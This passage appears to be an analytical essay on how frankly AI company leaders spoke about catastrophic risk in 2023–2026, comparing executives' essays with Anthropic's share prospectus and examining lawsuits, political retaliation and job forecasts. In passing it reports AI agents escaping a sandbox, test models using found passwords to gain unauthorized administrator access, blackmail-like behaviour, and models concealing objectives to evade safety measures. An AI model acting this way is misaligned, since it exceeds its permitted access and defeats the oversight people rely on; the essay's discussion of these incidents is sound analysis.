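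Huang has been even more consistent. At a conference in San Francisco on September 15, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown and Huang advised the industry to "run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

Only Microsoft's leaders noticeably changed their stance. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of resident evaluators, though he objected to a handful of companies controlling the effort. In September Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it "an immense challenge" to control something more intelligent than all of humanity. In the same essay he criticized people for treating Anthropic's Claude as if it were human, which he thought made the risks worse. Such a warning is less damaging to Microsoft than to Anthropic.

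### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It warned of companies using AI to develop better AI until progress outran "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

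Most signers were staff, but several were executives. Nolan lists Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman did not sign, as The Standard noted in *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, although he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Nolan found the 2026 text "notably careful and slightly vague." The 2023 extinction statement was vague in a different way, since it named the worst outcome but contained no specific request. The 2026 signers made a definite request and described the danger more mildly, as a loss of understanding or control. The 2026 statement was probably riskier for an executive to sign, because a government might act on it.

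Zhao's signature stands out because Meta's chief scientist was calling for restraint while its chief executive argued for wider access. On the day the statement came out, Zuckerberg was presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against domination by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, but they show that a company's most prominent leader can be a poor guide to what its other leaders will say in public. Pachocki also went beyond Altman's July remark. In early September he wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped how serious the stakes are, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

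### What employees said

Staff below the executives used stronger language. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier," compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In the same week, Altman said that the industry may have to pace itself. Both men worked at OpenAI, whose agents had just escaped. One would expect this difference in language if Altman were holding something back, but he may just be less worried than Gao.

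On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives," in a post that drew more than 110 million views, Axios reported. A departing employee has less to lose by criticizing his company, so the reply from Evan Hubinger is better evidence of how freely insiders speak. Hubinger, who had defended the RSP's clarity in 2023, still worked at Anthropic and led its Alignment Science team. He publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Many people took the post for a blunder or for marketing.

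This was about as frank as a public statement gets by all four measures, except perhaps that Coxon's post had prompted it. Hubinger gave a number, a time limit and an admission that hurt his employer. His figure isn't comparable with Amodei's 25 percent, because Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly," which covers many disasters that people would survive, and he set no time limit. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at more than 10 percent, which could well be the gloomier view even though the number is lower.

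In 2023, the most widely quoted estimate of the probability of catastrophe came from a chief executive. In September 2026, the new estimate came from the head of a research team, and the figure Axios gave for Amodei that week was a year old. Neither Amodei's June essay nor Altman's best-known remarks that summer gave odds. Chief executives may have become warier of stating probabilities, or reporters may just have had other things to quote. Even if chief executives have become warier, the public still got an estimate from an employee.

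### Who became more guarded, and when

Of the four leaders who had regularly warned of catastrophe by 2023, only Altman went through a guarded period. It had begun by May 2025 and lasted until July 2026, when he started to speak openly about slowing down, though less starkly about disaster than he once had. Amodei became more open from June 2026. By September he was giving dates, admitting incidents at his own company and making a pledge, but he did not give a new estimate of the odds. Hassabis and Musk kept saying much the same things as before. Nadella became somewhat more open in September 2026, while Zuckerberg and Huang remained as dismissive as before.

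The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic thus spoke more frankly in the summer of 2026 than at any other time since 2023, when critics had more of their words on record than ever. Altman's remarks from 2025 alone would suggest that executives had become less frank.

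## How Anthropic's share prospectus compares with its leaders' essays

Anthropic's leaders gave several of their frankest warnings while the company was preparing to sell shares. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the public. It made the prospectus public on October 26. Amodei's call for a slowdown and Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction both came between those dates. Anthropic covers many of the same dangers in the prospectus, but investors can sue over what it wrote or left out there.

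Before the prospectus was published, commentators speculated about how its lawyers would describe catastrophic risk. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a column published two days after Coxon resigned, business reporters called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting the risk-factor section themselves. A writer for the website The State of AI expected a "translation," in which catastrophe would appear as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and legal liability.

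### Liability for false statements and for omissions

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates a material fact. They can also sue if it omits a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who sign and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

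Securities law protects opinions more than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. Amodei's 25 percent estimate would be an opinion. A cautious lawyer would still want it left out of the prospectus, because a buyer who sued would first ask how Amodei arrived at it.

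An invented example shows how the two kinds of liability affect wording. Suppose a serious AI incident has a one-in-five chance of happening. A company can leave the danger out of its prospectus, warn of it in general terms, or forecast a particular kind of incident by a particular date. If the incident happens, buyers recover $100 million if the company left the danger out, $10 million if it gave a general warning, and nothing if it gave a detailed forecast. But the detailed forecast has a 60 percent chance of being wrong in some respect, which costs the company $50 million where the law punishes false statements.

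| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | Law punishes only false statements | Law punishes only omissions | Law punishes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| General warning | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Detailed forecast | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A company selling shares answers both for what it says, which encourages silence, and for what it omits, which encourages full disclosure, so a general warning is its safest option. An accurate account of a past break-in can't later turn out to be false, so the company has a legal reason to describe it and no legal reason to be vague about it. The company is therefore likely to be general about the future and fairly exact about the past.

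American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material, and so whether omitting it can create liability, by weighing its probability against its magnitude. The magnitude that counts is the effect on the investment, even when the danger is human extinction. Someone who paid Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share can lose at most $83 a share. As a shareholder, that person has the same expected loss, $8.30 a share, from a 10 percent chance of extinction as from a 10 percent chance of an ordinary bankruptcy. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so lawyers plan for lawsuits over disasters that most people survive. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the company had said little about the risks to people other than investors, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

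### Passages side by side

*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reproduces much of the filing's most quoted sentence. In it, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developed and operated without appropriate safeguards.

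The table compares the filing with statements that Anthropic's leaders made elsewhere. One of these came after the filing, when Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, soon after the sale closed. The last prospectus entry comes from the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| | Leaders in their own words | Prospectus |
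|---|---|---|
| Probability | Amodei, 2025: 25 percent that things go "really, really badly." Hubinger, Sept. 2026: above 10 percent for extinction within a decade. | Advanced AI "could" pose existential risks (ABC News). |
| Scenario | Amodei, Sept. 2026: within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could take over the internet. | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (ABC News). |
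| Who causes the harm | The risks depend on "the choices made by the people who build it" (Amodei). | AI systems, particularly if "misused, replicated, weaponized" or left to run with much autonomy (ABC News). |
| What the company would give up | "We must slow the pace"; "prudence over profit" (Amodei). | Directors must "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the public benefit (Anthropic). |

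The word "could" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a near certainty. The lawyers aren't entirely to blame for the missing probability, since Amodei's 2026 essays don't give one either. In the November essay he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because builders can change the odds. That is a good reason to attach conditions to an estimate, but a weak reason not to give one. Reporters used his older estimate instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cited his 10 to 25 percent alongside the filing and described it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei had been talking about a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and NewsBusters made the same mistake in 2023.

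The filing is much vaguer than Amodei about what might happen but quite exact about what already has, as one would expect from a company that can be held liable for both false statements and omissions. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Some of this was not new. ABC News had apparently already covered Anthropic's admission that its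 models hacked three organizations during tests.

Some of the disclosures concern Anthropic's ability to tell whether its models are safe. According to Nolan, the company wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result." It also wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. These admissions are awkward for the company because the reliability of the Risk Reports it now publishes depends on those measurements.

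The prospectus's most lawyerly wording is about who causes the harm. "Concerns have been raised" reports only that some people are worried, which is true whether or not they are right, so no plaintiff could prove it false. Readers can't tell from the sentence whether Amodei is one of those people. Hubinger, by contrast, had written in September about what he and his colleagues believed. Anthropic uses the active voice and the first person to describe what its products can already do, telling investors that "our most capable models have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

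Much of the filing presents catastrophe as a business problem, as the writer for The State of AI had predicted. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its business could suffer if progress outpaced its ability to evaluate new models, and that an accident with a rival's model could cause a public backlash. But the prediction was only half right, because the company also stated the danger to humanity plainly.

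NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes an amended version of the prospectus that refers to existential risks "to society" instead of to humanity. That sounds milder, but the filing is repetitive, so the quote may come from a different passage and not from a revised one.

### Profit and safety in the filing

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He read the filing as saying that the company would accept resident evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also found that Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. In September, Amodei had cited that same process as a reason to slow down.

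The point about rivals is consistent with Amodei's September essay, in which only the step on evaluators was unconditional. The filing and the essay differ mostly in emphasis. Amodei had presented commercial pressure as something to resist, while Anthropic told investors in the filing that its success depends on having the best models, and that capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reported.

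If Mowshowitz is right that the prospectus plays this down, the law doesn't explain it very well. A company that seriously expected to give up a year's revenue for safety would have a strong legal reason to tell investors, who could otherwise sue when the revenue disappeared. Anthropic may think its warning about balancing profit against public benefit is enough. It may also have wanted to reassure investors, or it may not expect safety to cost that much.

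### Played down, or unusually candid?

More broadly, Mowshowitz complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats aligning Anthropic's models mostly as a routine problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Mills called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning." They disagree less than it seems, because Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic says elsewhere, while Mills was comparing it with other companies' filings.

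Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary by Mills's standard. Its risk section is 69,800 words long. Among the other technology filings Axios compared, the longest risk section was 50,400 words, and Meta's was 15,600. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Length is a poor measure of candor, though, because text vetted by lawyers is almost always repetitive, and Mowshowitz found that many passages recur several times.

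The lawyers also weren't responsible for everything he disliked. The prospectus opens with a letter from the founders, who wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good." Amodei had written more darkly in January, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were ready. But his essays have long paired such warnings with promises of cured diseases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found it frustrating that Amodei always feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential. The founders were also writing to potential investors, which could have softened their prose even without the threat of a lawsuit.

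Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) gives a more skeptical explanation of the warning, which is that securities law required Anthropic to include it. That law protects only people buying shares. If this explanation is right, the filing is good evidence in favor of legal accountability, because liability led a company to put the risk of extinction in writing while it was raising money.

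This explanation does not easily account for SpaceX, which sold shares under the same law in June 2026 and owns an AI company whose head, Musk, has warned of catastrophe for years. Yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in a filing. So companies had some choice under the law about how much to say, and Anthropic said more than SpaceX did.

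Anthropic's employees may have narrowed that choice by speaking frankly. The phrase about concerns "within our organization" probably refers partly to Hubinger. If the prospectus had left out extinction, a shareholder's lawyer could have quoted his September post to show that the company knew of the danger and concealed it. Informal remarks can therefore increase what a company later has to disclose. That gives executives at other companies a reason to keep their estimates to themselves until their companies have sold shares.

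The warning did not noticeably deter buyers. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. A day later it announced that it would sell 980 million at $83. The shares closed 17 percent above that price on November 19, though they have since fallen. Investors may have read the warning and accepted it, or taken it for boilerplate. Either way, executives now have less reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk for fear of frightening investors.

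### What leaders could say during the offering, and what they said

Federal law forbids a company to offer its shares before it files a registration statement, and the SEC treats publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. If the company breaks the rule, buyers can demand their money back and the SEC can delay the sale. Lawyers therefore tell executives to say little during this time, known as the quiet period. *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 offering. Google then added the whole article to its prospectus, which made the founders' informal remarks subject to full legal liability.

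The rules allow a company to announce a planned share offering with few details. On June 1, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft and had not yet set the price or number of shares, and it added that the notice was not an offer to sell anything. Companies may also keep releasing the factual information they normally give customers. After the public filing, executives can pitch the shares to investors in person, but written offers must be part of a prospectus or meet similar SEC rules.

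The rules meant to restrain promotion before a share offering did not stop Amodei from publishing his September essay. Companies don't usually promote their shares by warning that their industry might lose control of its products. The timing also helped, because SEC rules generally protect statements made more than 30 days before the filing if they don't mention the offering, and Amodei published his essay 44 days before.

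Once the sale was under way, Anthropic's promotional material was more cheerful than its list of risks. The offering website featured a sentence from the founders' letter about faster growth and cures for major diseases. Only one of the eleven chapters in the investor video dealt with safety, and that chapter also covered research on more powerful models.

Amodei spoke more freely at the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, the day after the registration statement took effect. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company's "most difficult safety work lies ahead of us." Amodei also promised, "unequivocally," that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. Amodei then added, according to NPR, "We will not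 bend to either business nor political pressure." Daniela Amodei told the audience that people had called the company weird, and she credited its "safety-first" culture for the difference (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

Amodei made his pledge without any condition about rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, he promised more in a speech than the company was willing to promise in the document that buyers relied on. He spoke after the registration statement took effect, so the strict liability for its contents doesn't cover his words. Shareholders could still sue him for fraud, but they would have to show that he knew he was misleading them or was reckless about it. The pledge would be hard to break in any case, because Anthropic decides when it is confident enough.

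He was more concrete on CNBC that day. He compared recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and said that Anthropic had chosen to drive at perhaps 90. By that comparison, pacing means going about 50% faster than before. Huamani reports that Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. His comparison can't be checked against that measurement, but nobody who heard the interview should have expected Anthropic to slow down in absolute terms.

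The November 30 essay, which also announced the 14-day wait, is franker about what the company would not give up. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believes that people can build AI safely. Amodei added in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Lifland, who forecasts AI progress and wants a pause as soon as possible, objected to the policy, which he could do because Amodei had stated it clearly.

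SpaceX's leaders kept speaking publicly during their own offering, so how much an executive says in the quiet period depends a good deal on how much risk they will accept. OpenAI's prospectus does not appear to be public. The company filed preliminary paperwork in June, according to NPR, and Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans. A company has to publish its filing at least 15 days before it formally pitches the shares to investors. Until OpenAI does so, outsiders can't compare Altman's warnings with the company's draft.

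## What frank speakers have been penalized for, and by whom

Shareholder suits are one of several things that might make AI executives speak more cautiously. Since 2023, people in the industry who spoke frankly have also had to contend with antitrust lawyers, an angry president, a suspicious public and their own employers. The argument about chilling effects blames critics who treat remarks as pledges. Testing it requires identifying who imposed each penalty and what they objected to.

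### The antitrust suit over the slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, hoping to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly in public on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. The plaintiffs argue that a slower pace gives subscribers less for their money than competition would have. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the companies as accused of restraining competition by "publicly agreeing" to the slowdown. The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began to form months earlier, according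 to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026).

American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement can be illegal even if it is unwritten or public. The ban doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs say they object to competitors settling the pace of AI development among themselves, but don't mind the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or seeking an antitrust exemption. They don't dismiss the danger either; their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

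The companies can't count on winning by showing that a slowdown would make people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. AI companies would probably do better to argue that they never reached an agreement.

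The defendants have a good case based on the remarks alone, since Musk and Hassabis were only agreeing with an opinion. Altman did promise to let in outside evaluators, but doing so need not slow anything down. He also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it started reassuring the public, which the plaintiffs could present as a decision to go ahead without permission. The suit is the clearest example so far of people treating AI executives' informal remarks as binding.

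The case is unusual, though, because the plaintiffs fear that the executives will keep their word, when the usual complaint is that an executive has broken it. A company could defend itself by showing that its leader's post committed it to nothing and that it kept racing as before. The suit therefore threatens a leader who meant what he said more than one who only wanted to sound responsible.

The possible damages are also much larger than the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53. In a hypothetical case, 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less to them. Each subscriber loses $12, for a total of $120 million, which American antitrust law triples to $360 million. Even a one-in-fifty chance of losing such a case gives the companies an expected loss of $7.2 million, before legal fees.

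Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay, asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," but he endorsed a joint slowdown without waiting for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for companies this powerful. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reduce the uncertainty that, according to Schauer, keeps people from saying lawful things.

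Lawyers were warning executives about public remarks to rivals long before this suit. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after accusing it of using a call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. A cautious lawyer would therefore have worried about the September posts even if critics never mistook opinions for pledges.

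No court appears to have ruled on the subscribers' claims by early December 2026. If the suit had frightened the executives, they would probably have stopped endorsing joint action and talked only about their own companies. Amodei's November statements partly fit that pattern, since his pledge at the Nasdaq exchange and the 14-day wait both concern Anthropic alone. But he made the offer about evaluators unconditional in September, before anybody sued. And if Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, Anthropic told investors five weeks after the suit that it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Lawyers who were badly worried about the suit would probably have removed that statement.

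OpenAI also paused training on its own. Fortune reported on September 26 that the company was pausing for a second time because its agents had escaped from a sandbox again. Under the plaintiffs' theory, a company may pause on its own, so the suit gave OpenAI no reason to keep quiet about it.

Musk, whose company is now a defendant alongside OpenAI, had already used one of Altman's warnings in court. His first complaint in *Musk v. OpenAI*, filed in 2024, quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Musk's lawyers used the post to show that Altman had claimed to share Musk's fears shortly before proposing that they start a nonprofit laboratory together. This helped explain why Musk had trusted Altman, but the promise he accused Altman of breaking was about the laboratory's nonprofit purpose.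 His lawyers relied mainly on emails and founding documents as evidence of that promise.

### The president and the Pentagon

Politicians have punished frank speakers more openly than litigants have. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Another was "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Such action could hurt the company, because the government approved 219 workers for it under the H-1B program for skilled foreigners between fiscal years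 2021 and 2026.

A company selling shares has a legal reason to list dangers like these even if they are unlikely. But Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy and backing political groups, which is more telling because it shows the company had considered the political consequences of speaking and decided to accept them.

Amodei had already faced some of these penalties. In September, Trump called him a "perfect little angel" in a hostile social media post. That month, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. The movement tries to get the most good out of charity and has close ties to AI safety research. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo's author, an outside political adviser to Trump, wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and counted Amodei among its builders. Amodei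 has denied being a member of the movement. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with Trump, officials advised against it because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird."

Altman, Musk and Hassabis had also called for a slower pace by then, but Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei. If they had objected only to the remark, they would presumably have gone after all four men. Curi and Caputo report that Trump's allies found Amodei an easy target because of his politics, his focus on safety and his earlier falling-out with the administration.

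The worst of those quarrels began over terms of use, not over anything Amodei had said about catastrophe. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Trump accused the company of trying to make the Department of War "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

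In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for organizations in hostile countries. Rahman writes that no other American company has publicly received it. By June the department was moving work off Anthropic's models and had announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider," Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue at risk.

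The courts have so far disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan. Retaliation here means punishing somebody for protected speech or similar activity, so the August ruling gives other executives some reason to fear that they will lose contracts if they publicly disagree with the government.

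Anthropic got into trouble by sticking to limits it had set on how the military could use its models. That gives executives little reason to fear critics who compare their words with their deeds. Executives might conclude that they should be careful about which limits they announce, but the episode isn't evidence that people mistake their forecasts for promises.

The punishment also did not stop Amodei from issuing warnings. His June and September essays, published after the designation, were blunter than his earlier writing. He and his sister have kept their distance from effective altruism, but Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, well before the memo, that she didn't "identify with that terminology." Retaliation may have done more to deter executives who saw it happen to someone else, but that is hard to show because there is no statement to quote when an executive decides not to give a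 warning.

### Warnings about jobs

AI executives noticeably changed what they said about unemployment. In 2023 Altman told The Atlantic that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop," and complained that many people in AI pretended the technology would only be good. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* contrasts this with a 2026 Reuters interview, in which he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office work, having expected AI to eliminate more of those jobs by then. Amodei, who had warned of a white-collar bloodbath, began saying that cheaper AI could create new demand for workers, according to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*.

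Chris Lehane of OpenAI moved in the same direction. In 2025 he wanted the industry to "be straight up" about who might lose their jobs, but in 2026 he called some of the public discussion "not necessarily responsible." Mustafa Suleyman is a less convincing example. Early in 2026 he predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. He later explained that he had meant tasks, not whole jobs, which Gizmodo treats as a retreat even though he had said "tasks" the first time.

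Axios points out that the change came just before the expected share offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic, when executives were speaking to investors as well as the public. "It's part fundraising," the podcast host Steve Dowling said of their public statements. But investors may not dislike forecasts of job losses. Software that can do an accountant's work is worth more to an employer than software that helps with her email, so an executive who wanted a high share price might well exaggerate the threat to accountants' jobs.

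The investor explanation also fits poorly with what the same people said about catastrophe. Amodei and Anthropic kept arguing for a slowdown while preparing the share offering, and Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing." If Amodei was softening his message for investors, it is odd that he did not soften this part of it.

A simpler explanation is that the job forecasts were wrong, as Altman said his had been. Job forecasts often come with near dates, and by 2026 anyone could compare them with actual employment, but nobody could check a forecast of civilizational catastrophe that way. An honest forecaster would therefore have revised his view of jobs and kept warning about catastrophe, as Amodei did.

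Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking the share offerings and the employment figures are equally likely to have caused the change. She thinks an executive trying to please investors would have had a 25 percent chance of continuing his catastrophe warnings, and one following the evidence a 75 percent chance. Learning that the warnings continued should raise the probability she gives to the employment figures from 50 to 75 percent.

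A third explanation, public hostility, passes the same test. Gizmodo attributes the change to it, citing a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work. An NBC poll found that only 26 percent viewed AI positively, and local opponents were stopping data centers that the companies needed. Executives trying to calm the public would have started with jobs, whatever they believed about extinction. Lehane called for milder language during the personal attacks on AI leaders, so their safety may have mattered more to him than share prices or accuracy.

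Altman's admission at least shows what can happen to a leader who follows the honesty rule. He said publicly that his forecast had failed and described how events had differed from it. Gizmodo used the admission in its subheading as an example of executives changing their message for public relations. The penalty was mild, but it fell on behavior that people on both sides of this dispute should want to encourage. A reporter could instead have checked whether the employment figures supported him.

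### Leaving a company in order to speak

An employer has more power over a researcher than a newspaper has over a chief executive. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 specifically to speak freely about risk, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton wrote on Twitter when he left that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how this would affect Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. By his account, he had held back out of regard for his employer, without needing to be threatened. The public heard more from him after he left.

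Other people have spoken out on leaving, but it is less clear that they left in order to speak. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril." Leike may have left because he disagreed with the company's priorities, in which case his resignation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have let him say as an employee.

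OpenAI once used money to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and OpenAI dropped it. This is the plainest case of a penalty aimed at speech itself, and it covered true criticism as well as false.

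By September 2026 some employees were saying such things without leaving. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he backed Coxon and gave his odds of extinction. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other safety researchers there, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate." Hinton had resigned from Google before giving odds similar to Hubinger's. Anthropic may tolerate more public disagreement than Google did, but these are too few people to be sure.

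The audience had also grown. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of the views Coxon's got, though Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical. He thinks public anger about data centers had made people more willing to listen, and that posts spread partly because they are already popular. In Schauer's terms, speakers may have become bolder because they had more to gain, even if the penalties had stayed the same.

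### Which penalties could explain a change in speech

A penalty can explain why someone became more guarded only if it came before the change or they could see it coming, and only if speaking more guardedly made such a penalty less likely. Comparing them with leaders who faced the same penalty and did not change also helps. The table applies these tests to the main cases, including California's suit against OpenAI over its safety assurances.

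| Penalty | Trigger | Timing | Change in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust suit by subscribers | Public support for a joint slowdown | Sept. 2026 | Amodei's November pledges cover only Anthropic, but he had made one like that before the suit. |
| Attacks by Trump and his allies | Safety warnings, Amodei's politics and earlier quarrels | Feb. to Sept. 2026 | Amodei's warnings became blunter. |
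| Supply-chain-risk designation | Refusal to drop limits on military use | March 2026 | No retreat in Amodei's warnings about catastrophe. |
| Possible loss of investors | Forecasts of job losses | Before the 2026 share offerings | Leaders softened forecasts about jobs. Anthropic kept warning of catastrophe. |
| Public hostility to AI | Fear of job losses, anger about data centers | First half of 2026 | Leaders softened forecasts about jobs, and Lehane urged milder language. |
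| Constraints of employment | Remarks that could hurt the employer | Until May 2023, for Hinton | Hinton spoke more freely after he resigned. |
| State suit against OpenAI | Reassurances about safety | Nov. 2026 | Too recent to judge. |

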